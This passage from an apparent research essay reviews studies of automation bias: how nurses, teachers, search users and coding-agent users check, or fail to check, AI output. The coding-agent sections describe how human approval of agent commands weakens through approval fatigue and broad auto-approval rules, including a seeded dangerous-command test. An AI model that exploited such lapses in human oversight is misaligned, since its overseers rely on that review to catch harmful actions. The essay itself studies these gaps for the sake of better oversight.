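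*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), written by the researchers themselves, reports a still larger effect on nursing students. In their study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten real intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Performance was measured by how much more concern participants showed for emergencies than for other cases. They did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A fall of 100% means that participants were no more concerned about emergencies than about other cases, and a larger fall means that they were more concerned about the patients who were not emergencies.

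Nurses handled some of these cases easily without help. The researchers say that lack of effort does not explain the result, and that participants did not consciously hand the decision to the AI. Instead, the prediction seems to have changed how they read the patient's data. If so, asking them to check more often would achieve little, because they were already looking at the evidence that contradicted the AI.

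Doctors can miss an AI's errors even when they see how patients fare. Digital Health Insights, a health technology publication, reports on experiments in which an AI system classified patients by their sensitivity to a treatment. In one experiment, patients recovered exactly as often without the treatment as with it, but the doctors who saw these outcomes failed to notice that it was useless. They did no better than lay people had in an earlier study. This makes the previous section's estimate, that a simulated user would resume checking after about 21 answers with feedback, look optimistic.

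In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work each, with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, so the proposed mark was either too harsh or too lenient. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the proposed mark, and half that an AI had. The teachers then gave their own mark.

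When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were further from the fair mark if they thought the proposal came from an AI. The difference was 22% after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds. When the proposed mark was too lenient, thinking it came from an AI made no significant difference.

The 22% refers to the size of the error that remained, not to the number of teachers who corrected it, although the result is often retold as teachers correcting the AI less often. On average, 1.39 points of the three-point error remained when it was attributed to a colleague and 1.59 when it was attributed to the AI, a raw difference of 14%. The AI label therefore did modest damage. The more striking result is that human reviewers also check other people's work poorly, since nearly half of a plainly visible error remained even when it was attributed to a colleague.

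The effect of the AI label was clearest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, although the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to how competent the AI seemed. That explanation is doubtful because teachers on average rated the AI grader as less able than the human one, and they gave those ratings only after choosing a mark.

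None of these professionals had used the aid for long. Each teacher saw a single mark and each nursing student ten cases. These studies therefore show automation bias (accepting wrong advice from a machine) in new users, but not that it increases with experience.

### How far this carries over to chatbots

On the first premise, the older studies support a narrower claim than a steady fall in checking: people who have not seen an aid fail watch it less closely than people who have, especially when they are busy. A chatbot user who has never noticed an error is in the first group. But when researchers measured checking directly in the Berlin experiments, it did not decline over a run of correct diagnoses.

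Chatbot users could be more or less careful than the people in these experiments. A chatbot user asks for each answer and can take as long as she likes over it, whereas a fault in the flight simulator disappeared after ten seconds. But the students on the simulated spacecraft had learned how to verify every diagnosis and had all the readings one click away. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar regulation may not know where to check the answer, and no experimenter has told her to check it.

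A chatbot's reliability varies a great deal from one kind of question to another, so someone who asks a mixture of easy and hard questions might stay as alert as the people whose program alternated in reliability, but only if she notices some of the errors. A user who spends her first months on easy questions, as the bookkeeper did, sees almost no variation in reliability.

The biggest gap in this evidence is that every aid had a fixed job. A program that monitored four gauges, for example, could not answer questions about other subjects. These studies therefore cannot show whether people ask harder questions as they gain experience, and they provide little evidence on whether people who learn to trust an aid on one kind of question also trust it on another.

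Bahner and colleagues came closest to testing this when they found that people judged an aid's alarms and its diagnoses separately. If chatbot users do the same for different kinds of question, neither two hundred good answers about payment terms nor an error in one will change how much they trust an answer about certificates. Other researchers have found that distrust spreads from one function of a machine to another, so the question was not settled even for simple aids. It may also be easier to judge an alarm and a diagnosis separately, since they look different on the screen, than to do so with two chatbot answers that look alike.

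## Whether checking falls as people gain experience with language models and AI search

The Berlin students used their aid for two hours at most. People now use language models for months or years, and the companies that run the models can record much of what their users do. These records show that users of coding agents stop approving each action in advance as they gain experience, but it is much less clear that they check less overall. In AI search, many people hardly check from the start, others check every answer, and users of one research tool opened the evidence more often after a few tries.

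The best study would follow the same people for months, count every check they made, and keep their tasks equally hard. Most studies of behaviour instead compare new users with long-standing ones, or cover a single session. People who distrust a tool tend to stop using it, so long-standing users differ from new ones in more than experience. Surveying the same people repeatedly is easier, but they may not remember or admit how little they check. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of which everyday tasks people would hand over to AI agents, still listed long-term studies as future work in November 2026.

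### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

An AI agent is a model with tools for actions such as running commands or editing files. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, used to ask users by default to approve each action in advance. Users could turn these requests off for a whole session (full auto-approval) and could interrupt the agent while it worked.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users who had few previous sessions with users who had many, and also gives figures for Anthropic's own staff.

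| What Anthropic counted | Less experienced, or earlier | More experienced, or later |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% (experienced users) |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, and half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds.

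Anthropic's explanation is that users change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each action, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, auto-approvals and interruptions both rise because of this change, not because users become careless.

The doubling of auto-approval is weaker evidence of growing trust than it looks. Anthropic points out that manual approval was the default, so people who wanted auto-approval from the start still counted as approvers until they found the setting. The comparison also covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than most to let an agent run unsupervised even in their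 first week.

The extra interruptions also have more than one possible cause. More frequent interruptions in auto-approved sessions could explain the whole rise from 5% to 9% only if users interrupted about 21% of turns in those sessions and 1% in the others, assuming that both kinds of session have equally many turns and that nothing else changes with experience. That gap is very wide, so part of the rise probably has another cause. One cause Anthropic suggests is that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

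Users also interrupt for reasons other than checking. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other users had all the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they inform or correct the agent in about three turns out of a hundred. But these counts don't include users who watch closely and find nothing wrong, so people may check more often than they interrupt.

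While staff interventions fell by about 40%, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs less correcting, so the staff could have watched as closely in December as in August and still stepped in less. They could also have watched less closely, and the count of interventions can't show which happened.

Anthropic also looked at software that other companies build on its models. It found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

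This comparison is between tasks rather than stages of experience, so it bears on the first premise only if complex tasks come mostly from experienced users, which Anthropic thinks likely but could not measure. Anthropic's other explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. In Claude Code, people interrupted more on complex tasks, and the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users who no longer approve each step of a difficult job may therefore still pay more attention to it than to an easy one.

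Anthropic warns that software is unusually easy to supervise, because developers can test it, compare versions and review it before release. The bookkeeper cannot test her certificate rule by running it. In fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as writing it, which Anthropic says may include law and medicine, people may change their methods more slowly or differently.

### Whether interrupting can replace approving

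Giving up approvals does harm only to the extent that approvals catch errors, and later figures suggest that they catch few. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. This is weak evidence by itself, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was safe. Anthropic also ran a test with a seeded error, in which a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a practice environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one harmless request on screen.

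Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. In the formula for undetected errors, this percentage is the checking rate multiplied by the detection rate. If everyone who read the command would have recognised the danger, the testers were reading about one request in seven.

Testers also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session, about 17% of the time early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester met a single dangerous command, so this drop compares different people, and those who got through 50 or more requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same problem among its users as "approval fatigue".

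Anthropic published the test to support its own product, an automated check that reviews each action in place of the user. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less at stake than developers working on their own code, so they may have been more careless. But even if real developers blocked twice as many of these commands, they would still miss nearly three-quarters of them.

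So a user who stops approving each command may not lose much protection. After 50 approval requests, users catch about one dangerous command in twenty, so they would be better protected if they caught even slightly more by watching the agent and interrupting it. Anthropic doesn't report how many errors users catch by interrupting, so it is unclear whether experienced users are better or worse protected than beginners.

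Approval also lets a user refuse an action before it happens, whereas an interruption may come too late. Users can undo most actions, so a late correction is usually good enough. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of tool calls in other companies' software appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. For those actions, approval protects the user better than watching does, provided that the user reads the request.

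People do seem to read some requests. When Claude Code proposed a plan for a whole task, users rejected it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for requests to carry out single actions. Some of those rejections must reflect a change of mind and not a mistake in the plan, but users who approved plans without reading them would not reject two in five. One decision about a plan can also cover dozens of later actions, so a developer who stops approving single commands but reads every plan has shifted her checking to decisions that each cover more work.

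Anthropic's records show a decline in step-by-step approval, but not whether developers check less overall, because they don't count how often developers test the finished program or read its code. A developer has to do one of these to find out whether the program is right, since approving commands or interrupting the agent doesn't establish that. Someone who auto-approves every command and then reads each changed line checks more thoroughly than someone who approves eighty commands one by one and ships the result unread.

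That decline may be larger than it appears in the February figures. By June 2026, half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written standing rules that let it run some commands without asking. Most of these rules were very broad. A rule that permits any Python program, for example, permits almost anything. The share of users with standing rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off altogether.

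In August 2026, Anthropic made its automated check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. New users on those plans no longer start by approving each action, so future records will contain fewer approvals even if users' trust has not changed.

### Tiredness within a single sitting

The testers' record got worse within an hour or so of clicking rather than over months, and boredom may explain that better than trust. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline. Thirteen people at a US research lab worked on eight questions, such as how far apart the birthplaces of two basketball award winners are. For each question, they received a plan of linked steps divided among agents for searching, coding, arithmetic and common sense. They had to fix any mistakes in the plan and find the right answer.

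At the beginning, participants recomputed figures by hand and opened the results of intermediate steps. In the second half, they hurried to finish and often accepted results that merely looked plausible. A survey alone would not have shown this decline, because the same participants had rated themselves an average of 5.31 out of 7 for usually verifying what a language model tells them.

Their trust apparently rose from 3.62 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale as their checking fell, which He and colleagues call a "trust-fatigue paradox". The rise is doubtful because the two scores come from different questions, the first about information from language models in general and the second about a particular feature that merged or split steps of the plan. The researchers also based their account of the fall in checking on observation and did not count the checks.

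Fatigue reduces checking only until a person has rested, but trust can build up over months and last. Each participant attended one session of 70 to 171 minutes, so the study cannot separate the two effects. If fatigue was the main cause, as He and colleagues believe, their result is a reason to take breaks and to check the most important steps first, but it gives little support to the idea that months of use make people careless.

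### Search users who hardly checked to begin with

If almost no one checks at first, checking cannot fall much with experience. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 90 people to choose between two sports utility vehicles for a delivery business, five times. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length. Of the participants, 51 used a search tool built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. The tool answered in sentences and did not show its sources. The rest used an ordinary search engine.

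People using the language model and people using the search engine did about equally well on the first four choices, but the language model group took about half as long. The fifth choice involved the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, and the model tended to get its cargo space wrong because it confused the figure for folded seats with the figure for upright ones. On that choice, 47% of the language model group chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search engine group.

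The individual records are worse than the average suggests. All 24 people who chose correctly with the language model had received accurate answers, often because they had reworded the question or split it into several. The other 27 all received a wrong answer and accepted it without asking again about a particular vehicle or measurement.

The records give little sign that participants became less careful after four good answers in a row, though they may have. The people with the language model were already faster on the first choice, and most of them used only one query each time. Since everyone saw the faulty answer last, the experiment cannot show how many would have caught it at the start. The results fit better with the idea that people check less because a direct answer seems to settle the matter, whereas they have to look at sources when given a page of links.

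Afterwards, both groups rated the reliability of their results similarly high, although more than half of the people with the language model had just relied on a wrong figure. People would give such ratings if they counted the errors they missed as successes.

In a second experiment, with 120 people and an older model, one version of the tool coloured a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. Another version also coloured the more probable measurements green. On the difficult choice, 26% of people who saw no colours chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both.

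Most of the gain came from people asking follow-up questions. Without colours, 19 people asked the tool for the whole comparison at once on both of the last two choices. All 19 chose correctly the first time and incorrectly the second, and only two of them asked a useful follow-up question on either choice. With colours, 5 of the 24 people who asked for the whole comparison at once followed up on the easy choice, and 15 of 31 did on the difficult one. People had been willing to check, but they couldn't tell from an answer without colours when they should.

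The improvement was partly due to the experiment's set-up. The researchers had secretly given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the difficult choice. A second query was therefore much more likely to correct the mistake than in ordinary use, where a model may well repeat it.

### People who always check and people who never do

Checking was much easier in an experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). The 199 participants answered six factual multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. With each question they saw a chatbot's answer and links to sources, and three of the six answers were wrong. A button next to the chatbot opened a Google search. Participants could also use any other website or chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages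 they opened.

Most participants checked on either every question or none. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one page outside AI tools on every one of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and 54 did so on only some questions. Whether people looked elsewhere hardly depended on the question or on whether the chatbot's answer was correct. They opened no fewer outside pages on later questions, but they wrote to the chatbot less, which the researchers attributed to fatigue. The session took about 20 minutes on average, so participants had less time to tire than in the planning study.

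If habits are this fixed, checking may fall because a few people stop abruptly, rather than because each person gradually checks less, as the bookkeeper did. An office's average checking rate could fall from 50% to 40% because everyone checks a little less, or because one person in ten goes from checking everything to checking nothing. In the second case, those few people let through nearly all of the additional errors, and the average doesn't show who they are.

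In Yazan's study, 41% of participants always checked, which is surely higher than in everyday use and far above the 13% in the survey by Kelley and colleagues. The participants knew that software was recording their browsing, and having a search button probably encouraged them to use it.

Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more opened fewer outside pages. Pyae had earlier found no detectable link between trust and checking. Yazan and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they recorded what people did and measured trust with four questions instead of one. However, their participants rated their trust only after the task, so checking may have influenced trust as well as the other way around.

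Frequent users trusted chatbots more (a correlation of 0.33), which might suggest that they check less. But they also knew more about chatbots and AI (0.41), and people with more of this knowledge were better at finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. Experience may therefore make people both less inclined to check and better at noticing errors, and these correlations don't show which effect is larger. Yazan and colleagues left frequency of use out of their statistical models, so they don't directly estimate how it relates to checking.

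The experiment mainly tested the effect of the chatbot's manner. For about half of the participants, chosen at random, the chatbot used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" This friendly version did not change how often people opened other pages, but it made them more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. The statistical evidence for this second effect is modest (p = 0.03). If the effect is real, a change of tone can lead people to accept more errors even when they check just as often.

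Participants mostly searched for themselves, and the chatbot's own links made up just 1% of the outside pages they opened. Searching independently is in principle the better check, because a page that caused the chatbot's error can also mislead a reader. People who consulted more AI tools were more accurate, but people who opened more outside pages were not, probably because the researchers had chosen questions on which web pages disagree and had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common but misleading search results. A hasty search could easily turn up the same mistake, so even someone who keeps checking every answer for years may catch few errors of this kind.

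### Researchers who learned where the evidence was

*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) follows the same people from query to query, which few other records allow. It uses logs from February to August 2025 from Asta, a research assistant made by the Allen Institute for AI. Asta consists of two tools. ScholarQA writes a report with citations, and clicking a citation opens the passage meant to support the claim. PaperFinder lists papers, each with a short generated summary of why it is relevant and a link to the paper's own page.

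Between users' first and fourth queries, the rate of clicking on evidence in ScholarQA rose by 27%, while the rate of clicking through to papers from PaperFinder fell by 24%. These are relative changes, so a rate of 10% would have risen to 12.7% in ScholarQA and fallen to 7.6% in PaperFinder.

Haddad and colleagues think that ScholarQA's users discovered that they could verify claims by looking at the cited work. If so, experience increased checking, which is contrary to the first premise but consistent with the rule about worthwhile checks. A newcomer who does not know that the supporting passage is one click away overestimates the effort a check takes. Once she knows, a doubt that was too weak to prompt a check before is enough to make her look. Experienced users of any assistant may also know which websites to trust and what to search for, which should partly offset the effect of growing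 confidence.

The researchers say PaperFinder's list gave users enough context that they no longer needed to open the papers. That could be efficient or careless. People often open a paper from a list of results to use it rather than to check it, as they would a link on a search page. But users who stop opening papers rely more on the generated summaries and cannot notice when one misdescribes its paper.

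Both trends may partly reflect which users stayed. Only about 40% of users made a second query, and people who clicked on something during their first visit were more likely to come back. If the later rates include only users who remained, some of the rise in ScholarQA's click rate could come from non-clickers leaving. The same departures would have raised PaperFinder's click rate, but it fell, so the fall is the more convincing result.

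Four queries are also very little experience, about as much as the bookkeeper had after her first morning. Changes over so few queries are more likely to come from learning how a tool works than from seeing a long record of good answers.

Users may click more often without checking the claims most likely to be wrong. They followed a link to a paper from 5.5% of the ScholarQA reports that a language model graded as high quality, and from 3.8% of those it graded as low quality. If users clicked mainly because they suspected a mistake, we would expect more clicks on the low-quality reports. They probably clicked mostly on what interested them. Some of the 27% rise in evidence clicks may likewise reflect more curiosity about the papers rather than more doubt about the claims.

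### Surveys that lasted months

Users explaining their own plans come closest to describing the first premise. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), a study of a system that helps organisers coordinate with other people, participants' ratings of how much they relied on it rose from 4.90 to 5.75 out of 7. One participant said, "I would intervene more at first," and explained that a system that kept getting things right could act more independently. This policy is sensible for a tool with one job but risky for a general assistant that is better at some tasks than at others.

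Surveys that follow the same people over time give less consistent results. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 114 people rated their dependence on AI at three points over more than a year. The average rose from 6.01 to 6.87, and the over-reliance part of the measure also rose. Both their positive and their negative attitudes to AI weakened over the same period.

WRKdefined's podcast summary *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Human Reliance on Generative AI* describes a larger study that questioned more than 1,000 Americans in six rounds over ten months. They became less willing to hand tasks over to AI and to tell it things about themselves, especially for activities with personal meaning. Their willingness hardly changed for professional writing. In the summary's interpretation, people were gradually learning where AI is useful to them, not simply getting used to it.

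These results can both be true. Someone might stop asking a chatbot to write birthday messages but come to depend on it at work. Changes in public mood could also affect either study. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most clearly among young adults. If a survey follows only existing participants, researchers cannot tell whether their views changed because of their own experience or along with everyone else's. Recruiting some new users in each round would help separate the two.

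Willingness to delegate affects the number of undetected errors differently from checking, because it changes which tasks the assistant gets. If an experienced user stops giving an assistant the tasks it does badly, the remaining answers will contain fewer errors, and she can check a smaller share of them without letting more errors through. But if she gives up only the tasks that feel too personal to delegate, as many of these Americans apparently did, the remaining answers may be just as error-prone as before.

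## Whether experienced users ask harder questions

Long-standing users of AI assistants bring them more demanding work than newcomers do. But the second premise holds only if individuals move on to harder questions as they gain experience, and studies that follow the same people over time have found much less change. There is hardly any evidence about niche questions like the bookkeeper's.

### Old and new users of Claude

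The most detailed comparison is in Anthropic's March *Economic Index report* (2026), which used conversations from one week in February. Anthropic estimated the years of schooling needed to understand each prompt, and found that the estimate rose by almost one year for every additional year since the user had signed up. People who had signed up a year earlier used Claude for personal matters in 38% of their conversations, compared with 44% for the newest users. Long-standing users were more likely to ask about AI research, revising manuscripts or raising money for a start-up, while newcomers were more likely to ask for haikus, sports scores or ideas for party food.

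Claude also rated conversations as successful about 5 percentage points more often when the user had signed up at least six months earlier. The gap was 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and 4 points when it also controlled for factors such as the model and the user's country. These longer-term users worked back and forth with Claude more and handed over whole tasks less, although in Claude Code, experienced users more often let the agent act without approval.

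Long-standing users' lead in success rate shrank from 5 points to 3 when Anthropic compared people doing the same task, which is a reason to doubt that they bring Claude tasks it is bad at. If they did, those tasks would have been holding down their success rate, and their lead should have grown in the same-task comparison. Their tasks were, if anything, ones that tend to go slightly better. The schooling a task requires also measures how hard it is for people, which can differ from how hard it is for a model. A textbook statistics question requires more schooling than the bookkeeper's question about certificates, but a model is much more likely to get it right.

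However, the success rate is a poor guide to undetected errors. If the bookkeeper thanks the assistant for its wrong answer and leaves, the conversation looks like a success. Working back and forth gives users more chances to notice a mistake, but it isn't the same as checking. Someone can ask three times for a shorter version of a wrong answer without checking it.

### Early adopters and people who quit

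Anthropic points out two ways that comparing long-time and new users could mislead. Early adopters may have been different from the start. If many were programmers, for instance, they probably asked demanding questions on their first day. Also, people who signed up a year ago but no longer use Claude do not appear in the data.

The second problem can produce a trend even if nobody changes. Suppose 100 people sign up in the same month, 50 with demanding work and 50 with casual questions. A year later, 40 of the people with demanding work still use the assistant, but only 20 of the casual users do. People with demanding work now make up two-thirds of the group instead of half, so the average question is harder even though each person asks the same sort of question as before. Comparing people who do the same task does not remove this problem, because those who stayed may still differ from those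 who left.

The average prompt on Claude's website became simpler between November 2025 and February 2026, as the schooling needed to understand it fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years. Personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total, with more questions about topics such as sport and home maintenance. Anthropic attributes this partly to an influx of casual users.

Newcomers are unlikely to explain the whole fall. Prompts from people who had used Claude for at least six months needed about 6% more schooling than other people's, or roughly 0.7 years. For newer users alone to lower the average by 0.3 years, their share of conversations would have had to rise by more than 40 percentage points in three months, unless the newest users asked much simpler questions than other recent users. Part of the fall probably came from programmers, who were moving their work from the website to tools such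 as Claude Code. A programmer who did this would seem, from the website alone, to be asking Claude easier questions while giving it harder work in those tools.

### Following the same people

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by following the same people over time. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot connected to a search engine, from April to September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so most of the people they studied were probably new to it. They then compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last quarter.

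Individual users changed very little. Their sentences, the measure of complexity, became 6% to 10% longer, and they completed at most 2% more of their tasks. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. From their first conversations, those who would become heavy Copilot users wrote longer sentences and brought different kinds of task.

Copilot's users as a group changed about three times as much as individuals did. Simple factual look-ups fell from 62% of tasks to 49%, while requests to gather information for some larger purpose rose from 13% to 19%. Most of the change came from new users, who wrote more complex requests than earlier users did. New Claude users, however, wrote simpler requests than earlier ones. Comparing old and new users can therefore overstate or understate how much individuals change.

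The Copilot results do not rule out that users moved to harder questions. Sentence length is a crude measure of difficulty, and the completion measure is weak because two people who labelled a sample of conversations agreed on only 62% of them. The averages could also hide users who changed in opposite directions. Assistants were much less capable in 2024 than they are now, so users had less reason to bring them harder work.

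People also used Copilot for 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject in the last quarter of their active days than in the first. This narrowing counts against the second premise if they were settling on uses that worked. But a narrower range can also contain harder questions. For example, someone who now uses an assistant only for import rules may be asking about increasingly obscure ones.

Anthropic found slightly more variety among long-standing users, whose ten most common tasks made up 20.7% of their conversations, compared with 22.2% for newer users. These percentages measure variety across each group, so a hundred specialists in different fields would look varied even if each asked about only one thing.

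*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports a different pattern for individual users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Their messages became more alike over time, and they soon stopped trying new phrasings. But the number of different kinds of request they had made grew in proportion to the number of sessions, which suggests that people make new kinds of request about as often after fifty sessions as after five. That would not make their questions harder on average, but a user who has stopped checking would still regularly ask for things she has never seen the assistant do.

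Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found a larger change in use. Between June 2024 and June 2025, messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of the total. The rise came mainly from changes within groups of users who had signed up at about the same time, not from newcomers using ChatGPT differently. Tracking these groups removes the difference between early and late adopters, but it isn't quite the same as following individuals, because some people may have left the groups.

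This trend contrasts with the pattern at Claude, where long-standing users have fewer personal conversations than newcomers. Both results could reflect real changes in behaviour, because the two products attract different people. But the contrast would also appear if Claude's long-standing users were less inclined to personal use from the start.

Personal questions are not necessarily easier than work questions. A tenant who asks about the notice period for an unusual kind of lease is asking a niche question, and a wrong answer could harm her more than a clumsy sentence in a work e-mail. Work messages also more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, even as their share of all messages fell. Similarly, a user can ask more hard questions than before even if they make up a smaller share of her questions. She may then miss more errors in total, even though her rate of undetected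 errors falls.

### Longer tasks for coding agents

The clearest increase is in the length of tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They used a language model to estimate how long an experienced person would need to do each task without AI. The share of individual users who sent Codex at least one task estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. For tasks of an hour or more, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

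People who send more requests are more likely to send at least one long one, so heavier use could explain part of the increase. If every request had the same chance of being long, users would have had to send about 2.8 times as many requests to produce the whole rise in one-hour tasks, and about 14 times as many to produce the rise in eight-hour tasks. People therefore very likely did start giving Codex longer jobs.

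It is much less clear whether experience made them do so, because Johnston and colleagues did not separate old users from new ones in these figures. Weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, so most people using Codex in May had probably started recently. The researchers mention both better models and users' growing experience as possible explanations. If better models were the main cause, someone who began in May would have sent long tasks almost from the first day.

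The cause matters because better models may also make fewer errors. If a new model does an eight-hour job as reliably as the old one did a one-hour job, users who switch to the new model and the longer job face no more errors per task, though they have more work to check.

### Difficult questions and niche questions

The Codex figures do not show that people ask about rarer subjects, because a long task can consist entirely of familiar steps. The closest evidence comes from logs of the research assistant Asta, which Haddad and colleagues used to follow people from query to query. Broad exploration of a topic, as in "GLP-1 and diabetes", made up 61.2% of first queries, 55.6% of the second to tenth, and 53.5% of later ones. The share of queries that specified a research method rose from 41.8% to 47.2%, and the share that asked for a citation or evidence rose from 6.3% to 9.7%.

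Most of the fall in broad queries came within users' first ten queries, which suggests that people were learning what the tool could do rather than slowly coming to trust it. Fewer than 10% of users made ten or more queries, so some of the change may reflect who stayed, as with the clicks on evidence. A narrow question can also be about a topic with plenty of text written on it, such as randomised trials of a well-known diabetes drug.

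None of these researchers measured how often the subjects of people's questions occur in training text, and no study following individual users of ChatGPT or Copilot appears to have done so. There is no direct evidence, then, that people move to niche questions as they gain experience. The usual categories are too broad to show such a move. Hicke and Tomlinson sorted conversations into 30 subjects, and the bookkeeper's questions about a shipping term and about certificates could both fall under business and finance. Researchers could instead estimate how rare each question's subject is in a large collection of web pages, and check whether the subjects the same person asks about become rarer over several months.

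Experienced users might ask harder questions because they have already learned the answers to common ones. Once a bookkeeper knows what a standard shipping term means, she doesn't need to ask again, which leaves the less common questions of fact. But she still has to send payment reminders every month, however long she has used the assistant.

Her question in June had little to do with experience. She asked it because the firm changed supplier, and a bookkeeper who had started using the assistant that morning would have had to ask it too. Her five months of good answers changed whether she checked the reply. The worry therefore does not depend entirely on the second premise. Even if new and experienced users ask niche questions at the same rate, more errors get through when users check less, though fewer than if the questions also change.

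### Whether skilled users notice more failures

Harder questions do more damage if users also find it harder to notice when an answer fails. Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined this in *A paradox of AI fluency*, using about 27,000 WildChat transcripts from May 2023 to July 2025. They used a language model to rate each task's complexity and the user's fluency, meaning how skilfully the user worked with the AI. They used other models to find failures and class them as visible, invisible or mixed. A failure is visible, roughly, if the user shows signs of noticing it, such as correcting the AI.

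The most fluent users attempted harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent. They also had failures in 64% of their transcripts, compared with 24%. But 59% of the most fluent users' failures were visible, compared with 12% of the least fluent users' failures. Multiplying these percentages gives the share of all transcripts with each kind of failure.

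| Outcome | Most fluent users | Least fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | 37.8% | 2.9% |
| Mixed | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| Invisible failure | 14.1% | 20.5% |
| No failure found | 36.0% | 76.0% |

Whether the fluent users missed fewer failures than the least fluent depends on whether mixed cases count as invisible failures. If they do not, the fluent users missed failures in about 14% of transcripts and the least fluent in about 21%. If they do, the fluent users missed failures more often, in about 26% of transcripts compared with about 21%.

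Neither way of counting is clearly right. One reason to count a mixed transcript is that it may contain one failure the user caught and another the user missed. But the researchers' types of invisible failure include the "partial recovery", in which the user or the AI identifies a problem and only partly fixes it. Such a user was at most partly deceived. Other types, such as a conversation that stops before the user has what they wanted, need not involve a wrong answer.

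The comparison between fluent and other users is also partly circular, because questioning and correcting the AI makes a user count as fluent and makes a failure count as visible. A user's objection signals to the labelling models that something may be wrong, but if a user accepts a wrong date without comment, the models have to detect the error unaided, so failures among passive users may be more common than 24%. On the other hand, a user who finds a mistake by opening the regulation, and never mentions it to the chatbot, looks like someone who missed it.

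Fluency also differs from experience. Potts and Sudhof sometimes write as if users become fluent over time, but they rated each transcript separately and did not track users. Someone used to editing other people's work could be rated highly fluent on the first day, while someone with two years of practice could still accept whatever the AI produces.

WildChat is also an unusual collection. Hicke and Tomlinson found that its users resemble Copilot's heaviest users, and that 39% of its conversations begin with a repeated template, which suggests that programs sent many of them. Potts and Sudhof removed the two largest groups of templated conversations for their main analysis, which left 20,969 transcripts.

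Their most useful result for the second premise separates fluency from complexity. Among transcripts with a failure, each step up the four-level fluency scale doubled the odds that the failure was visible, after controlling for the conversation's length and subject. Each additional point of complexity cut those odds by 37% and the odds of a conversation having no failures by 40%. So fluent users' failures were more visible even though their tasks were harder.

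These estimates compare different conversations, so they can only suggest what would happen to one person. If they carry over to individuals, a user who takes on harder tasks without changing her habits will meet more failures and notice a smaller share of them. If the complexity of her tasks rose from the average for the least fluent users to the average for the most fluent, her odds of noticing a given failure would fall by roughly half. She would have to become about one level more fluent to make up for that.

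## Where language models make their errors

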